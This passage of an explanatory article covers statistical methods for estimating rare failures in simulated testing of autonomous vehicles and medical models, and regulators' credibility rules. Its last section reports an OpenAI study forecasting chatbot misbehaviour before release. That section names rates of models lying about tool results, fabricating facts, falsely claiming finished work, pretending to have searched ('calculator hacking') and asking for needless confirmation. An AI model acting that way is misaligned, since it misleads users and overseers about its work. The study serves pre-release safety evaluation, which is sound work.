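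If the levels are too far apart, every run may fail to reach the next one, and the algorithm of López and Azarbahram then returns an estimate of zero. It also returns zero if it uses up its simulation budget before the last level. In both cases the estimate has failed, and the zero is not evidence that the system is safe.

López and Azarbahram also replace the network simulator with a generative model trained to continue a sequence of network states from any point. They report that splitting beats plain sampling with either simulator. The learned simulator can be useful when no restartable simulator exists, but it must reproduce the last steps before a failure, and its training data may contain few examples of them.

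### Surrogate models

Bayesian optimisation fits a fast statistical model, called a surrogate, to past runs and uses it to choose the next one. Once the surrogate fits well, a team can also use its predictions on a very large number of cases to calculate the failure probability.

Moss and colleagues did this for their runway detector. They assumed that the angle of descent has a normal distribution around 3 degrees with a standard deviation of 0.5, and that the system is needed more often as the runway gets closer. After 999 simulator runs, they had the surrogate predict success or failure at each point of a fine grid over angle and distance. If ĝ(xᵢ) is 1 where it predicts a failure and 0 elsewhere, the estimate is

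μ̂ = Σ p(xᵢ) ĝ(xᵢ) / Σ p(xᵢ)

The estimated failure probability was 0.58%. Because the search had concentrated on the failure region, 571 of the 999 runs were failures, compared with about 6 expected from plain sampling. The estimate settled after a little over 400 runs. The true value for this detector is unknown, but 0.58% is common enough that about 17,000 plain runs could check it to within 10%.

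A surrogate can miss a failure region that lies between the cases used to fit it. Moss and colleagues tested this on an artificial problem with two separate square regions of failure, one less likely than the other. They gave each version of their search 90 runs and repeated it with five seeds. Most of the accuracy came from exploring uncertain areas. A version that did only this gave an estimate that was off by 4.4%, while one that only refined the edges of failures it had already found was off by 94%. The full method, which combined both with sampling inside the predicted failure region, was off by 3.6%.

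Exploration, like coverage, gets much harder as the number of inputs rises. One way to limit the resulting error is to use the surrogate only to choose the sampling distribution q, then run the real simulator on the draws and weight the results. Errors in the surrogate then make the estimate less precise, but they don't change its long-run average as long as q gives some probability to every possible combination of inputs.

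### Long sequences of disturbances

Importance sampling gets much harder when a failure takes many steps, because the weight of a run is the product of the weights at each step. Suppose a simulation has 100 steps with a normally distributed disturbance at each, and the tester shifts the mean of each disturbance by only 0.3 standard deviations. The logarithm of the total weight has a standard deviation of √(100 × 0.3²) = 3. A run's weight can easily be 20 times larger or smaller than a typical one, so a few runs dominate the estimate.

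Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer (2024), in *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals*, address this by letting the sampling distribution depend on the current state of the simulation. The tester can then push a pedestrian towards the car only when the push matters. Two small neural networks take the state and output the mean and spread of the next disturbance. Training works as follows:

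1. Keep a set of simulated runs, and in each round draw a new run to compete with each of them.
2. Score every run by its real probability, multiplied by a smooth measure of how close it came to failure and divided by its probability under the networks.
3. Replace the old run with the new one if the new score is higher. If it is lower, replace it with a probability equal to the ratio of the scores.
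4. Adjust the networks so that the disturbances in the current set become more likely.
5. At the end, estimate μ from the weights of all the failures drawn along the way.

Step 2 needs a smooth measure because nearly all the early runs are safe. With a strict pass-or-fail score, those runs would all get zero, and the networks would have nothing to learn from.

The researchers tested the method on four simulated systems, with ten trials of 50,000 runs on each. They took the true probability from 10 million plain runs. The table gives the average error and its spread across the trials.

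| System | Failures per 100,000 | Plain sampling | Cross-entropy | State-dependent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing pendulum, 20 steps | 2.0 | −39% ± 99 | −54% ± 5 | −4% ± 6 |
| Car at a pedestrian crossing, 100 steps | 5.9 | +15% ± 36 | −22% ± 11 | −2% ± 13 |
| Aircraft collision avoidance, 40 steps | 2.2 | +30% ± 55 | −18% ± 50 | −5% ± 27 |
| F-16 ground collision avoidance, 200 steps | 6.6 | +39% ± 88 | +63% ± 175 | +6% ± 10 |

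The pendulum can fall to the left or to the right, but the cross-entropy method learned to push it only one way. It therefore missed one of the two failure regions and reported about half the true probability of failure. The method's ten trials agreed closely, with a spread of only 5 points. A tester who judged by consistency would have trusted it more than plain sampling, which had a smaller average error.

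The state-dependent method had the smallest average error on all four systems, though its advantage was modest for aircraft collision avoidance. The reference values are uncertain. Ten million runs of the pendulum produce only about 196 failures, which gives a standard error of 7%, so an error of −4% is consistent with zero. The comparison also used a version of the cross-entropy method that ignores the state. A version that allowed several peaks might have found both directions.

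*Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, *Nature*, 2023) keeps the weights from becoming extreme by changing how the surrounding cars drive only at selected moments. At those moments, a selected car makes a dangerous manoeuvre with a probability that a neural network has learned. At all other times, the surrounding cars drive as human drivers do in recorded data, so the sampling distribution equals the real one and the weight for that step is 1.

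Ordinary reinforcement learning could not train such a network, because nearly all of its data came from moments when no crash was possible. The researchers removed those moments and joined the rest together, so that the reward from a crash went only to decisions that could have affected it. In a preliminary task, where the only aim was to cause crashes, this removed 99.3% of the time steps. The network trained on the remaining steps learned to cause crashes, while one trained on all the data made no progress.

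The reward penalised crashes that carried large weights, because these make the estimated crash rate imprecise. In the main simulation, a car drove 400 metres on a two-lane highway. It crashed in 1.58 of every 10 million runs in natural traffic and 3.21 of every 1,000 in the altered traffic. Reducing the margin of error to 30% of the estimate took 190 million runs in natural traffic and an average of 91,000 in the altered traffic, about 2,100 times fewer. At a simulated German roundabout, the altered traffic needed about 2,400 times fewer runs. Without retraining, the same altered traffic also made estimation about 1,000 times faster for a second driving system.

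These savings are far larger than those of O'Kelly and colleagues, partly because the event is rarer. As failures become rarer, the computation needed for plain sampling grows in proportion to their rarity, while the computation needed for a good sampler grows much more slowly.

Feng and colleagues conclude that the altered traffic gives the right crash rate, overall and for each type of crash. The overall agreement is good evidence, but at the measured rate, their 234 million runs in natural traffic would contain only about 37 crashes. Because these are divided among all the types, the comparison could not reveal even a large error in the rate for an uncommon type.

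In one experiment, a sampling network trained on runs it had generated itself caused more and more crashes during training but underestimated the crash rate. Training it on runs from a fixed source gave the right rate. A rising number of failures is therefore weak evidence that training is going well. A team should compare the weighted estimate with plain sampling on an event common enough to count, such as a near miss.

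### The assumed distribution

All these methods calculate the failure probability under p, the assumed distribution of disturbances. If p is wrong, more simulation makes the result more precise but doesn't correct the error that p introduces. O'Kelly and colleagues say that their probability is meaningful only to the extent that one can estimate the real distribution of traffic, and Moss and colleagues make the same point about their runway result.

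The estimated probability of a rare failure is especially sensitive to the distribution p because rare failures come from its tails, where there are few data. The table shows how small changes in the assumptions affect the chance of a sensor error above 4.

| Assumed distribution of the error | Failures per 100,000 | Compared with the first row |
|---|---|---|
| Normal, mean 0, standard deviation 1 | 3.2 | 1 |
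| Standard deviation 0.9 | 0.44 | 0.14 |
| Standard deviation 1.1 | 13.8 | 4.4 |
| Mean 0.2 | 7.2 | 2.3 |
| Heavier tails (Student's t, 10 degrees of freedom), standard deviation 1 | 60 | 19 |

An engineer who has measured the sensor 200 times knows the standard deviation only to within about 10%. Her data are therefore consistent with any failure probability from 0.44 to 13.8 per 100,000, a roughly 30-fold range, even if she is sure that the errors are normally distributed. A 10% standard error on an importance-sampling estimate would leave out nearly all of this uncertainty.

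Assumptions about independence can matter even more. Suppose a car fails to brake when four successive measurements are each off by more than 1.5 standard deviations in the same direction, and each measurement has a 6.7% chance of such an error. If the errors are independent, the car fails to brake in 2 of every 100,000 approaches (0.067⁴). If a dirty lens produces the same error in all four measurements, the car fails to brake in 6.7% of approaches, over 3,000 times as often.

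Importance sampling makes it cheap to test some of these assumptions. The simulator's response to a given disturbance doesn't depend on how likely the disturbance is, so the team can keep its old runs and change only the weights:

1. List the assumptions in p, such as the width of each distribution, the shape of its tails, the correlations, and how often each kind of situation arises.
2. For each one, choose the most and least favourable values that the data allow.
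3. For each alternative distribution p′, recalculate the estimate with weights p′(x)/q(x).
4. Check that enough failures still contribute by calculating (Σw)²/Σw² over the failing runs. This is the number of equally weighted failures that would give about the same precision.
5. If that number is small, draw new runs from a distribution better suited to p′.
6. Report the range of estimates along with the original one.

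In the sensor example, the 450 draws around 4 can also be reused for a standard deviation of 1.1, where they give an estimate with an error of about 9%. They are unsafe for the heavy-tailed alternative, which produces very large errors far more often than the sampler does, so one extreme draw could receive an enormous weight. The check in step 4 can miss this problem if no such draw has occurred yet, so it is better to draw a new sample whenever p′ has heavier tails than q.

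When a system has many uncertain inputs, a team needs to know which to measure more carefully. Monteiro and colleagues rank the inputs by Shapley effects, a method from game theory that assigns each input a share of the variation in whether the system fails. The method adds the inputs one at a time, records how much more of the variation each one explains, and averages the results over all possible orders. This gives a fair ranking even when inputs are correlated, such as rain and poor visibility. Earlier methods worked for up to about ten inputs. The 2026 version handles more, and it needs no further simulation because it uses only failing cases already produced by the probability estimate.

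The ranking still depends on p being right. An input can rank low just because the team has underestimated how much it varies, so a sensitivity test is worthwhile for the inputs with the least data, whatever their rank.

Reweighting also can't help with a disturbance that p leaves out. If the traffic recordings contain no drivers going the wrong way, a model built from them will probably never produce one. If there are 1,000 hours of representative recordings, the 3/n rule gives a rough upper limit of 3 wrong-way drivers per 1,000 hours. If the car crashes in half of such encounters, they could cause up to 1.5 crashes per 1,000 hours, however low the simulated crash rate is. To lower that limit, the team needs more recordings or separate evidence, such as police records of wrong-way driving.

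## When a simulated result can be trusted

A simulated crash rate is useful only if the car would also crash, or avoid crashing, in the same situations on the road. Simulator fidelity is how closely the system's behaviour in the simulator matches its behaviour in reality. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) describes two consequences of low fidelity. Engineers can become falsely confident in the system because a simulator that is less demanding than the road hides real failures. They can also waste time investigating false alarms, which are failures caused by faults in the simulator that would not happen on the road.

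False confidence is more dangerous than a false alarm. A team can discover a false alarm by trying to reproduce the failure on a test track, but it has nothing to reproduce when the simulation missed a failure.

How realistic a simulator needs to be also depends on what the team is testing. A simulator with crude graphics may be adequate for braking software that receives only distances and speeds, but useless for a camera system that has to recognise pedestrians.

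### Four sources of error

| Source of error | Example | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Physics or sensor data | Simulated tyres grip a wet road too well | Repeat the manoeuvre on a test track and compare |
| Behaviour of people | Simulated drivers give way too often | Start from recorded moments and compare what happens next |
| Frequency of events | The simulator produces too few wet nights | Count events in recordings that nobody used to build the simulator |
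| Software | The simulated car runs an older version | Feed both versions the same recorded inputs and compare the outputs |

For sensor data, the team should compare both how real and simulated images look and how the system responds to them. Lambertenghi and colleagues show a real and a simulated street that differ visibly in colour, road markings and the shape of the vehicles, and note that how such differences affect driving needs separate investigation. If, for example, the car recognises a pedestrian at 48 metres in the simulated view but at 40 metres in the real recording, then at 50 km/h it has about 0.6 seconds less to react on the road than in the simulation.

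Behaviour is harder to check because a recording shows only one way that events could have gone. If the new software brakes earlier than the car in the recording did, the recorded car behind may run into it, although a real driver would have slowed down. Simulated drivers that react solve this problem but may give way too often. The team can compare them with real drivers in many similar situations. If 30% of real drivers give way at a junction and 60% of simulated ones do, the simulator is too easy.

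An experiment in *Sim2Val* (Luo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) suggests that simulated driving results can depend a lot on whether other road users react. The researchers ran the same scenarios with road users who followed fixed paths and with road users who reacted. They measured how often the time to collision fell below one second, and at intersections the correlation between the two versions was only about 0.43. Both versions were simulations, so this doesn't show which is closer to reality.

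Engineers can test a simulator's physics and behaviour together by reconstructing real accidents. They rebuild a crash from skid marks, damage and data recorders, then check whether the simulator produces the same impact. Investigators usually have to guess some details, such as when a driver first looked up. If engineers adjust those details until the simulation matches, the match is only weak evidence that the simulator is accurate.

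Engineers check the software by replacing simulated parts with real ones. In hardware-in-the-loop testing, the car's own computer receives simulated inputs, which can reveal that it is slower than the workstation used for earlier tests. At 50 km/h, a car travels 1.4 metres during a delay of 0.1 seconds. In vehicle-in-the-loop testing, a real car drives among virtual traffic. Its brakes and tyres are real, but the test can't show whether its camera would recognise a real cyclist. Lambertenghi and colleagues therefore record separately how much of each part of a test is real: the scenario, road users, perception, localization, vehicle movement and control computer.

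Some simulators also give different results when the same scene is run twice. The team should repeat each simulated case to measure this variation before attributing every difference from reality to low fidelity.

Research on these errors rarely measures how they affect the final result. Lambertenghi and colleagues examined 235 studies, and only 61 reported more than one of four types of measurement: sensor data or perception, driving behaviour, vehicle dynamics and safety outcomes. Even measuring several together doesn't establish which error changed the outcome of a test. More realistic images may therefore be little evidence that a simulator predicts crashes better.

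### Correcting a simulated rate with matched cases

A team can also measure the combined effect of all these errors. It runs some cases both in reality and in the simulator, then adds the average difference to the simulated failure rate:

corrected rate = simulated rate on all cases + (real rate − simulated rate) on matched cases

Suppose an automated shuttle misses its marked stopping bay in 2.0% of 100,000 simulated trips. On 1,000 matched trips, it misses the bay in 3.0% of the real trips and 2.5% of the simulated ones. Adding that difference to the original simulated rate gives a corrected rate of 2.0 + (3.0 − 2.5) = 2.5%.

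The estimate from the real trips alone would be 3.0%. But the simulated shuttle did worse on those trips than overall, so they were probably slightly harder than average, and the correction allows for this.

The correction is more precise when the same trips fail in both reality and the simulator. Suppose 20 trips fail in both, 10 only in reality and 5 only in the simulator. The standard error of the corrected rate is then about 0.39 percentage points, compared with 0.54 for the real trips alone. If one trip fails in both, 29 only in reality and 24 only in the simulator, the corrected rate is still 2.5%, but its standard error rises to 0.73 points. In that case the team would have gotten a more precise estimate from the real trips alone, even though the simulator's overall failure rate was nearly right.

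Luo and colleagues handle this by giving the simulated results a weight β:

μ̂ = (1/n) Σ (Fᵢ − βGᵢ) + (1/k) Σ βG′ⱼ

Here F and G are the real and simulated results on n matched cases, and G′ are the results of k further simulations. Setting β to 1 gives the simple correction, and setting it to 0 ignores the simulator. With the best β, the variance of the estimate is

(Var(F)/n) × (1 − ρ² k/(k + n))

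where ρ is the correlation between real and simulated results. In the first shuttle example, ρ is about 0.72, the best β is about 0.8 and the corrected rate is about 2.6%.

The researchers tried the method on recorded drives, using a simulator that reconstructs the recorded scene. At intersections, they measured the closest distance to another vehicle in 138 matched drives and 781 further simulations. The correlation between the real and simulated distances was 0.995, and the combined estimate was as precise as one from 807 real drives.

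It helped much less with a four-legged robot, where the correlation between real and simulated errors in speed was 0.07. Adding 400 simulations to 200 matched tests reduced the variance by 0.3%. The researchers then used up to 50 of the matched tests to train a model that predicts the real error from the simulated one and the commanded speed. This reduced the variance by about 6%, which has the same effect as running about 6% more real tests, because variance is inversely proportional to the number of tests. The researchers put the equivalent at 38% more tests, but that figure leaves out the tests used for training.

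The formula assumes that matched cases and further simulations come from the same distribution. Luo and colleagues warn that real data often overrepresent interesting or dangerous situations, which can make the correction wrong for ordinary ones. The correlation of 0.995 may also be hard to maintain after a software update, because all the real drives and their simulations used the same driving policy. A new version may leave the recorded path, and the old drives then no longer show what it would do in reality.

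### Failures too rare to match

Suppose the simulated crash rate is 1 in 100,000 and the team has 300 matched runs. Almost certainly, none of them contains a crash in either version. The average difference is then zero, so the correction leaves the simulated rate unchanged. It also barely changes the calculated standard error, because all 300 pairs agree. But by the 3/n rule, 300 real runs without a crash are compatible with a crash rate as high as 1%, a thousand times the simulated rate.

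Teams therefore compare simulated and real runs on quantities that every run produces, such as the closest distance to another road user or the moment when the car starts to brake. Suppose a simulated car stops on average 5 metres short of a pedestrian, with a standard deviation of 1.25 metres. If the distances are normally distributed, the car hits the pedestrian in about 3 of 100,000 approaches. If the real car stops half a metre closer on average, with the same spread, the number rises to about 16.

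A few hundred matched runs, with a dummy in place of the pedestrian, would easily reveal this error. If the difference between real and simulated stopping distances has a standard deviation of 1 metre, 300 pairs give its average to within about 0.11 metres. Estimating a crash rate from this average still requires an assumption about the shape of the distribution's tail, which 300 runs are too few to test.

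Near misses are also only partly related to crashes. GlobalAutoRegs, a website that summarises vehicle regulators' working papers, describes a European Commission study of a driving dataset with 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. Distance to the vehicle ahead distinguished crashes from normal driving with an AUC of 0.883, and time to collision with an AUC of 0.832. These measures are therefore useful warnings, but the results don't show that they can predict the number of crashes.

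Some crashes happen without any near misses beforehand. A car that never recognises people in wheelchairs may keep a safe distance from everyone else. The team therefore has to compare how well the car recognises each kind of road user in real and simulated scenes.

When real tests are expensive, simulated results can also help testers choose which ones to run. *Coverage Aware Active Evaluation for Failure Discovery with Paired Systems* (2026) applies a version of the paired correction to small regions of similar scenarios to predict where the real system is likely to fail. A model trained on a limited number of real tests predicts the real results used in the pairs. The method can therefore direct testers towards failures, but a prediction that failure is unlikely cannot replace a real test.

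### Simulators that generate sensor data

Engineers traditionally build a virtual street from 3D models and write equations for what each sensor would detect. Learned simulators instead use neural networks trained on recordings. Some reconstruct a recorded scene and show it from a slightly different position of the car, as in the driving experiment by Luo and colleagues. The experiment's correlations above 0.9 are good evidence for this use, but they cover only two distance measures on two kinds of road, and the test used a company's internal simulator.

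Reconstruction becomes less reliable as the simulated car moves away from the recorded route, because the cameras never recorded the street from there. Waymo (2026), which runs driverless taxis, says that such methods produce visibly flawed images when the two routes differ too much. Its own World Model can generate the missing views, or an entirely new scene.

Waymo built its simulator on Genie 3, a Google DeepMind model that learned to generate interactive 3D environments from a large and diverse set of videos. The company then trained the model further to produce lidar readings like those of its own sensors. Engineers can change the weather with a written instruction, place other road users or send the car along a new route. They can also convert ordinary dashcam footage into what Waymo's sensors would have recorded.

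Waymo's examples show that the model can produce varied and convincing scenes. Waymo calls the results hyper-realistic, but its announcement gives no measurements of how closely the car's behaviour in generated scenes matches its behaviour in real ones. Someone deciding whether to rely on a test would need to know, for instance, how often the car misses a pedestrian in a recorded scene and in a generated copy of it.

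Independent research supports asking for such figures. Lambertenghi and colleagues cite studies in which failures found in simulation transferred only partly to a physical vehicle, and others in which different simulators gave different results for the same driver-assistance system. These findings concern simulators in general, so they don't show that Waymo's simulator has the same problems.

### Whether ordinary data can teach rare events

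Waymo says its model can simulate a tornado or an encounter with an elephant. According to Transport Topics, a company spokeswoman said that traditional simulation models are limited by the on-road data collected, while the new one can simulate situations the fleet has never observed.

By the 3/n rule, an event that has never occurred in a fleet's nearly 200 million driverless miles could happen about 1.5 times per 100 million miles, which is more than the American road death rate. The training data of a model trained on general video probably includes floods, snow and large animals, and the model can combine them with a familiar street.

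A video of a flood shows what the water looks like, but it gives much less information about how tyres grip the road beneath it or how a lidar pulse scatters from its surface. Waymo's model uses what it learned from 2D video to generate 3D lidar readings. If the company has no lidar recording of a real elephant, it can't check the generated readings directly. The simulation also doesn't show how often elephants appear on the road, since an engineer asked for this one.

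How much these errors matter depends on the purpose of the test. In falsification, where the team is searching for failures, an unrealistic flood may cause a false alarm, which engineers can investigate. But if the car passes in the same flood, the team can't conclude that it is safe in floods. It may have passed only because the simulated road was too easy to see or grip.

A team could test how well a generator simulates rare events by choosing a rare event it has already recorded, such as a wrong-way driver. It might remove every wrong-way driver from the fleet data used for training, use the generator to produce some, and compare the car's responses with those in the recordings. A mismatch would be a strong reason to distrust generated tornadoes, but a match would be weaker evidence in their favor, because the generator's original training videos may have included wrong-way drivers and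 because a tornado involves different physics.

### Synthetic patients and medical images

Hospitals have a similar reason to generate test data, since they may have few images from patients of a particular age, with a particular disease, taken on a particular scanner. The edited images in *Counterfactual Stress Testing for Image Classification Models* predicted the effect of a new scanner, but they predicted the effect of changing the patient's sex less reliably.

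One possible reason is that a scanner mainly affects how an image looks, while male and female patients also differ in anatomy and in how common each disease is. An editing model may reproduce the visible differences in its training data without representing the disease correctly.

Generated patients can also make a result look more precise than it is. Suppose the eye-screening programme has only 80 patients over 75 with disease that needs referral. If the retinal model catches 90% of them, the margin of error is about 6.6 percentage points. The programme could train a generator on these patients and produce 2,000 more, which would appear to reduce the margin to 1.3 points. But the generated patients add no observations of how the disease looks in old age. The generator may also use data from younger patients, but this helps only if the disease looks the same in both groups.

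Errors in the labels can make a good model look bad. If a tenth of the images generated as "diseased" show no visible sign of disease, a model that catches 90% of real cases will appear to catch only about 82%, assuming it raises a false alarm on a tenth of healthy-looking eyes. A model will look better than it is if the generator produces mostly textbook cases, which are easier than those in the clinic.

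The eye programme can check a generator with the 400 patients it already plans to photograph with both cameras. The generator would turn each old-camera picture into a synthetic new-camera picture, and the programme would compare the model's decisions on the synthetic and real new-camera pictures. If the decisions usually agree, including for diseased eyes, the programme could convert its older pictures to look for failures on the new camera. It would still need real pictures to test other changes, such as undilated pupils.

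### What vehicle regulators require

Regulators of automated vehicles accept simulation as part of the evidence, alongside track and road tests. They ask the manufacturer to show that its toolchain (the simulator and the models and programs that work with it) is credible.

UN Regulation No. 171 on driver assistance has been in force since September 2024. The version on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, includes an annex on assessing the credibility of a simulation toolchain. The assessment covers what the toolchain can do, how accurately it reproduces reference data, whether its data and algorithms are sound, how competent its users are, and whether it suits the intended test. The EU's approval rules for automated driving also include criteria for assessing results from such toolchains.

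In June 2026, the UN's vehicle forum adopted broader rules for automated driving, which require manufacturers to ensure their virtual testing tools meet strict credibility criteria (UN News, 2026). Under the draft rules, authorities would judge whether each test environment is suitable and could demand demonstrations, audits or further tests, according to the law firm Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). A proposed amendment summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) would also require manufacturers to document each toolchain's scope and identify its limitations. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the European Commission explained in an April 2026 proposal that assessors may run confirmatory tests virtually, but should keep them within what the toolchain can do.

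The rules exist as two legal texts, and neither automatically binds every country. The first, UN Regulation No. 185, was still pending in late 2026. According to a United Nations (2026) notification dated 30 July, it will count as adopted at the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of the treaty's parties object. It would take effect the same day, except in countries that object or choose not to apply it yet.

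The second text, Global Technical Regulation No. 26, takes effect only through each country's own process. Sidley notes that it does not automatically change American law. NHTSA, the American road safety agency, is instead updating voluntary guidance, which may include a chapter on advanced testing methods. It is taking comments until July 2027.

Regulators have not settled important details. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document* (2026) gives March 2027 as the earliest likely adoption date for a document explaining what evidence the automated-driving rules require. According to GlobalAutoRegs, a separate workshop on replacing physical tests with virtual ones in other UN rules did not resolve how to define levels of credibility or how large the safety margins should be.

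The assessment also depends heavily on what manufacturers report about themselves. *Why Model Credibility Isn't Enough* (2026) compares five frameworks for judging simulations and finds that they have few ways to verify such claims independently, a particular problem when an outside supplier provides the model. All five also assess models one at a time. Suppose a sensor model and a brake model each react 0.1 seconds too quickly, and each passes because its tolerance is 0.1 seconds. In a simulator that combines them, a car travelling at 50 km/h stops 2.8 metres short of where a real car would.

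An assessor can guard against both problems by choosing the matched cases itself and testing the complete toolchain against a real car. If the manufacturer has to submit its simulated results before the track test, it can't adjust the simulator to match the track results.

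## Replaying past conversations with an unreleased language model

A company about to replace one chatbot model with another already has many realistic test cases in its records of what users typed to the old model. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) give those messages to the unreleased model and count how often it misbehaves, a method they call deployment simulation.

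The user in a recorded conversation can't react to what the new model says, so each replay regenerates only one reply. Replaying a recorded drive has a similar limitation, because the other cars can't react to the new driving software.

### The five steps

1. **Sample.** Pick user messages at random from recent conversations with the old model. Keep each conversation up to that message and delete everything after it.
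2. **Regenerate.** Have the new model write the next reply, under conditions as close as possible to those of the real product.
3. **Audit.** Search the new replies automatically for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet.
4. **Estimate.** Fix a grader for each kind of misbehaviour, in this case a language model with written instructions, and count the share of replies it flags.
5. **Compare.** After release, run the same graders on real conversations with the new model and check the forecasts.

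Suppose a user asked the old model to look up two train fares and add them. The replay keeps the request, discards the old answer and has the new model generate a reply. If 20 of 200,000 replies generated this way contain a false claim that the model looked something up, the forecast rate after release is 10 per 100,000 replies.

The method uses r(X → Y), the rate at which model X misbehaves when it answers messages from model Y's conversations, to forecast r(X), the rate at which X actually misbehaves after release. A single reply can't show how the user would respond to the new model or where the conversation would go next. However, Williams and colleagues report that simulating several turns did not meaningfully improve the forecasts in early experiments.

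### The study

The researchers used about 1.3 million conversations with GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 from August 2025 to March 2026. With these they could make three forecasts, each predicting a model's behavior from conversations with the previous model. The sample covers only ChatGPT users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. It leaves out business accounts, software that calls the models directly and conversations with attached files.

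The graders looked for 20 categories of misbehaviour. Eleven concern harmful content, such as harassment, and the other nine mostly concern deceptive or evasive behaviour, such as falsely claiming to have finished work.

The researchers compared their forecasts with two alternatives. One assumes each rate will be the same as the previous model's. The other uses difficult prompts, which are real messages that made earlier models misbehave. OpenAI already reports results on such prompts in its system cards, the safety reports it publishes with new models, but only for harmful content.

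### Predicting the direction of change

Across the three releases, 13 of the rates that both methods covered changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation correctly predicted the direction of change for 12 of them, compared with 7 for the difficult prompts.

In three of their six misses, the prompts predicted no change because no model had failed any of the prompts on extremism. Excluding these three ties, the simulation was right in nine of ten cases and the prompts in seven, which is a small difference for so few cases.

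A team also can't know before release which rates will change by a factor of 1.5 or more. Across all 27 comparisons, the simulation was right 20 times and the specially written prompts were right 16 times. For the 14 smaller changes, the simulation was right 8 times and the prompts 9 times. The simulation is therefore most useful for warning of large changes, and it doesn't require specially written prompts.

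### Predicting the rate itself

The table shows some of the forecasts for GPT-5.4, per 100,000 replies.

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, real | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about the results of tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Fabricating facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
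| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The rate of lying about tools tripled, and the simulation predicted this almost exactly. Its worst forecast was for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. The simulation predicted that this would nearly disappear, but it became three times as common, so the forecast was too low by a factor of 21.

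Williams and colleagues report a correlation of 0.91 between the logarithms of the forecast and real rates over all three releases. Assuming that rates stay the same can also give a high correlation, because common behaviours tend to stay common. For GPT-5.4, the correlation calculated from the published rates is about 0.88 for the forecasts and 0.87 for the unchanged GPT-5.2 rates. The median error is a factor of roughly 1.5 for both.

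The formal test agrees. If a behaviour appears in K of N real replies, a forecast of p gets the score

−[K ln p + (N − K) ln(1 − p)] / N

where lower is better. The simulation scored better than unchanged rates in 11 of 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse (p = 0.66). Common behaviours carry the most weight in this score. The large gain on lying about tools almost cancelled the large loss on fabricated facts, and calculator hacking accounted for most of what remained. With so much depending on three behaviours, the test is poor evidence that the two methods are equally good, but it gives no support to the claim that simulation is better.

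The simulation was more accurate than a forecast of no change in 8 of the 11 categories where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. But looking only at these categories favours the simulation, because a forecast of no change is bound to do badly where the change was large.

### When the researchers made the forecasts

The researchers registered their forecasts and statistical tests in advance, so they could not adjust either to fit the results. They filed the first version in March 2026, before the release of GPT-5.4. After the release they made the simulation more realistic and filed new forecasts on 20 April, a day before anyone on the team looked at the real rates. They later corrected errors in the figures for both alternatives.

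| Version | Better than unchanged rates | Better than difficult prompts |
|---|---|---|
| March, before release | 11 of 20 (p = 0.64) | 7 of 9 (p = 0.13) |
| April, after release but before seeing the real rates | 12 of 20 (p = 0.20) | 8 of 9 (p = 0.006) |
| Final, corrected after seeing the real rates | 11 of 20 (p = 0.66) | 6 of 9 (p = 0.047) |

Only the March forecasts were made before the release, and neither of their results is statistically significant. The April update was legitimate because nobody on the team had seen the outcomes, but a company deciding whether to release a model would not have had the updated forecasts. Williams and colleagues say that the final result against difficult prompts should not count as confirmation, because they corrected the figures after seeing the real rates.

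OpenAI's summary of the research, *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), mentions neither the failed test against unchanged rates nor the update after release. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail* also omits the failed test.

### Where the errors came from

A forecast can be wrong because people send the new model different messages, or because the replay does not reproduce the conditions of the real product. To separate the two, the researchers also replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4. In general,

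r(X → Y) / r(X) = [r(X → Y) / r(X → X)] × [r(X → X) / r(X)]

The first factor on the right is the effect of using the old model's conversations. The second is the effect of the replay environment, and it measures simulator fidelity. The two effects can cancel and make the forecast exactly right by luck, for example if the old conversations halve the rate and the environment doubles it.

The environment caused most of the largest errors, including the one for calculator hacking. With a perfect environment, the worst remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The researchers suspect that the main cause was a difference between the software they used to generate replies and the software behind ChatGPT. They have since fixed this difference.

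The results also depend on which conversations are sampled. Misbehaviour rates often varied more from week to week for the same model than from one model to the next. Changes OpenAI made to the model's standing instructions may explain some of this variation. The researchers suggest sampling only the most recent conversations, although they used a longer period themselves.

A team can calculate r(X → X) only after release, but it can check the environment earlier by using the old model to replay its own conversations. In the GPT-5.6 system card, OpenAI did this with GPT-5.5 and found a median error of a factor of 1.2 for harmful content and 1.5 for misaligned behaviour. It then compared the simulations of the new and old models so that errors common to both would cancel. This resembles the correction with matched cases for vehicle simulators. The comparison fails if the environment affects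 the two models differently, for example by suppressing a behaviour that only the new model has.

The same system card forecasts a 40% rise in disallowed sexual content, from 0.05% to 0.07% of replies. OpenAI treated a change as real if its p-value was below 0.1 and did not correct for testing many categories. Under that rule, up to one in ten unchanged categories will seem to have changed.

Later forecasts have been hard to check. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) called the method experimental and warned of sometimes significant biases. By GPT-5.6, the company had changed its simulation so much that it could not fairly compare the GPT-5.5 forecasts with real rates. The GPT-5.5 card predicted about 56 cases of harassment per 100,000 replies. The GPT-5.6 card predicted 8.6 for the newer model, yet found no significant change in harassment between the two models. Most of the drop therefore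 probably came from changes in the measurement. A company that wants to test its forecasts should keep a copy of the original simulation and graders and run them after release, as the fifth step requires.

### Finding new kinds of misbehaviour

Calculator hacking first appeared in GPT-5.1. Williams and colleagues report that their automated audit would have found it before release, even though the old model's conversations contained no examples. But they ran this audit after the release, and calculator hacking was easy to detect because it was the most common misaligned behaviour in GPT-5.1.

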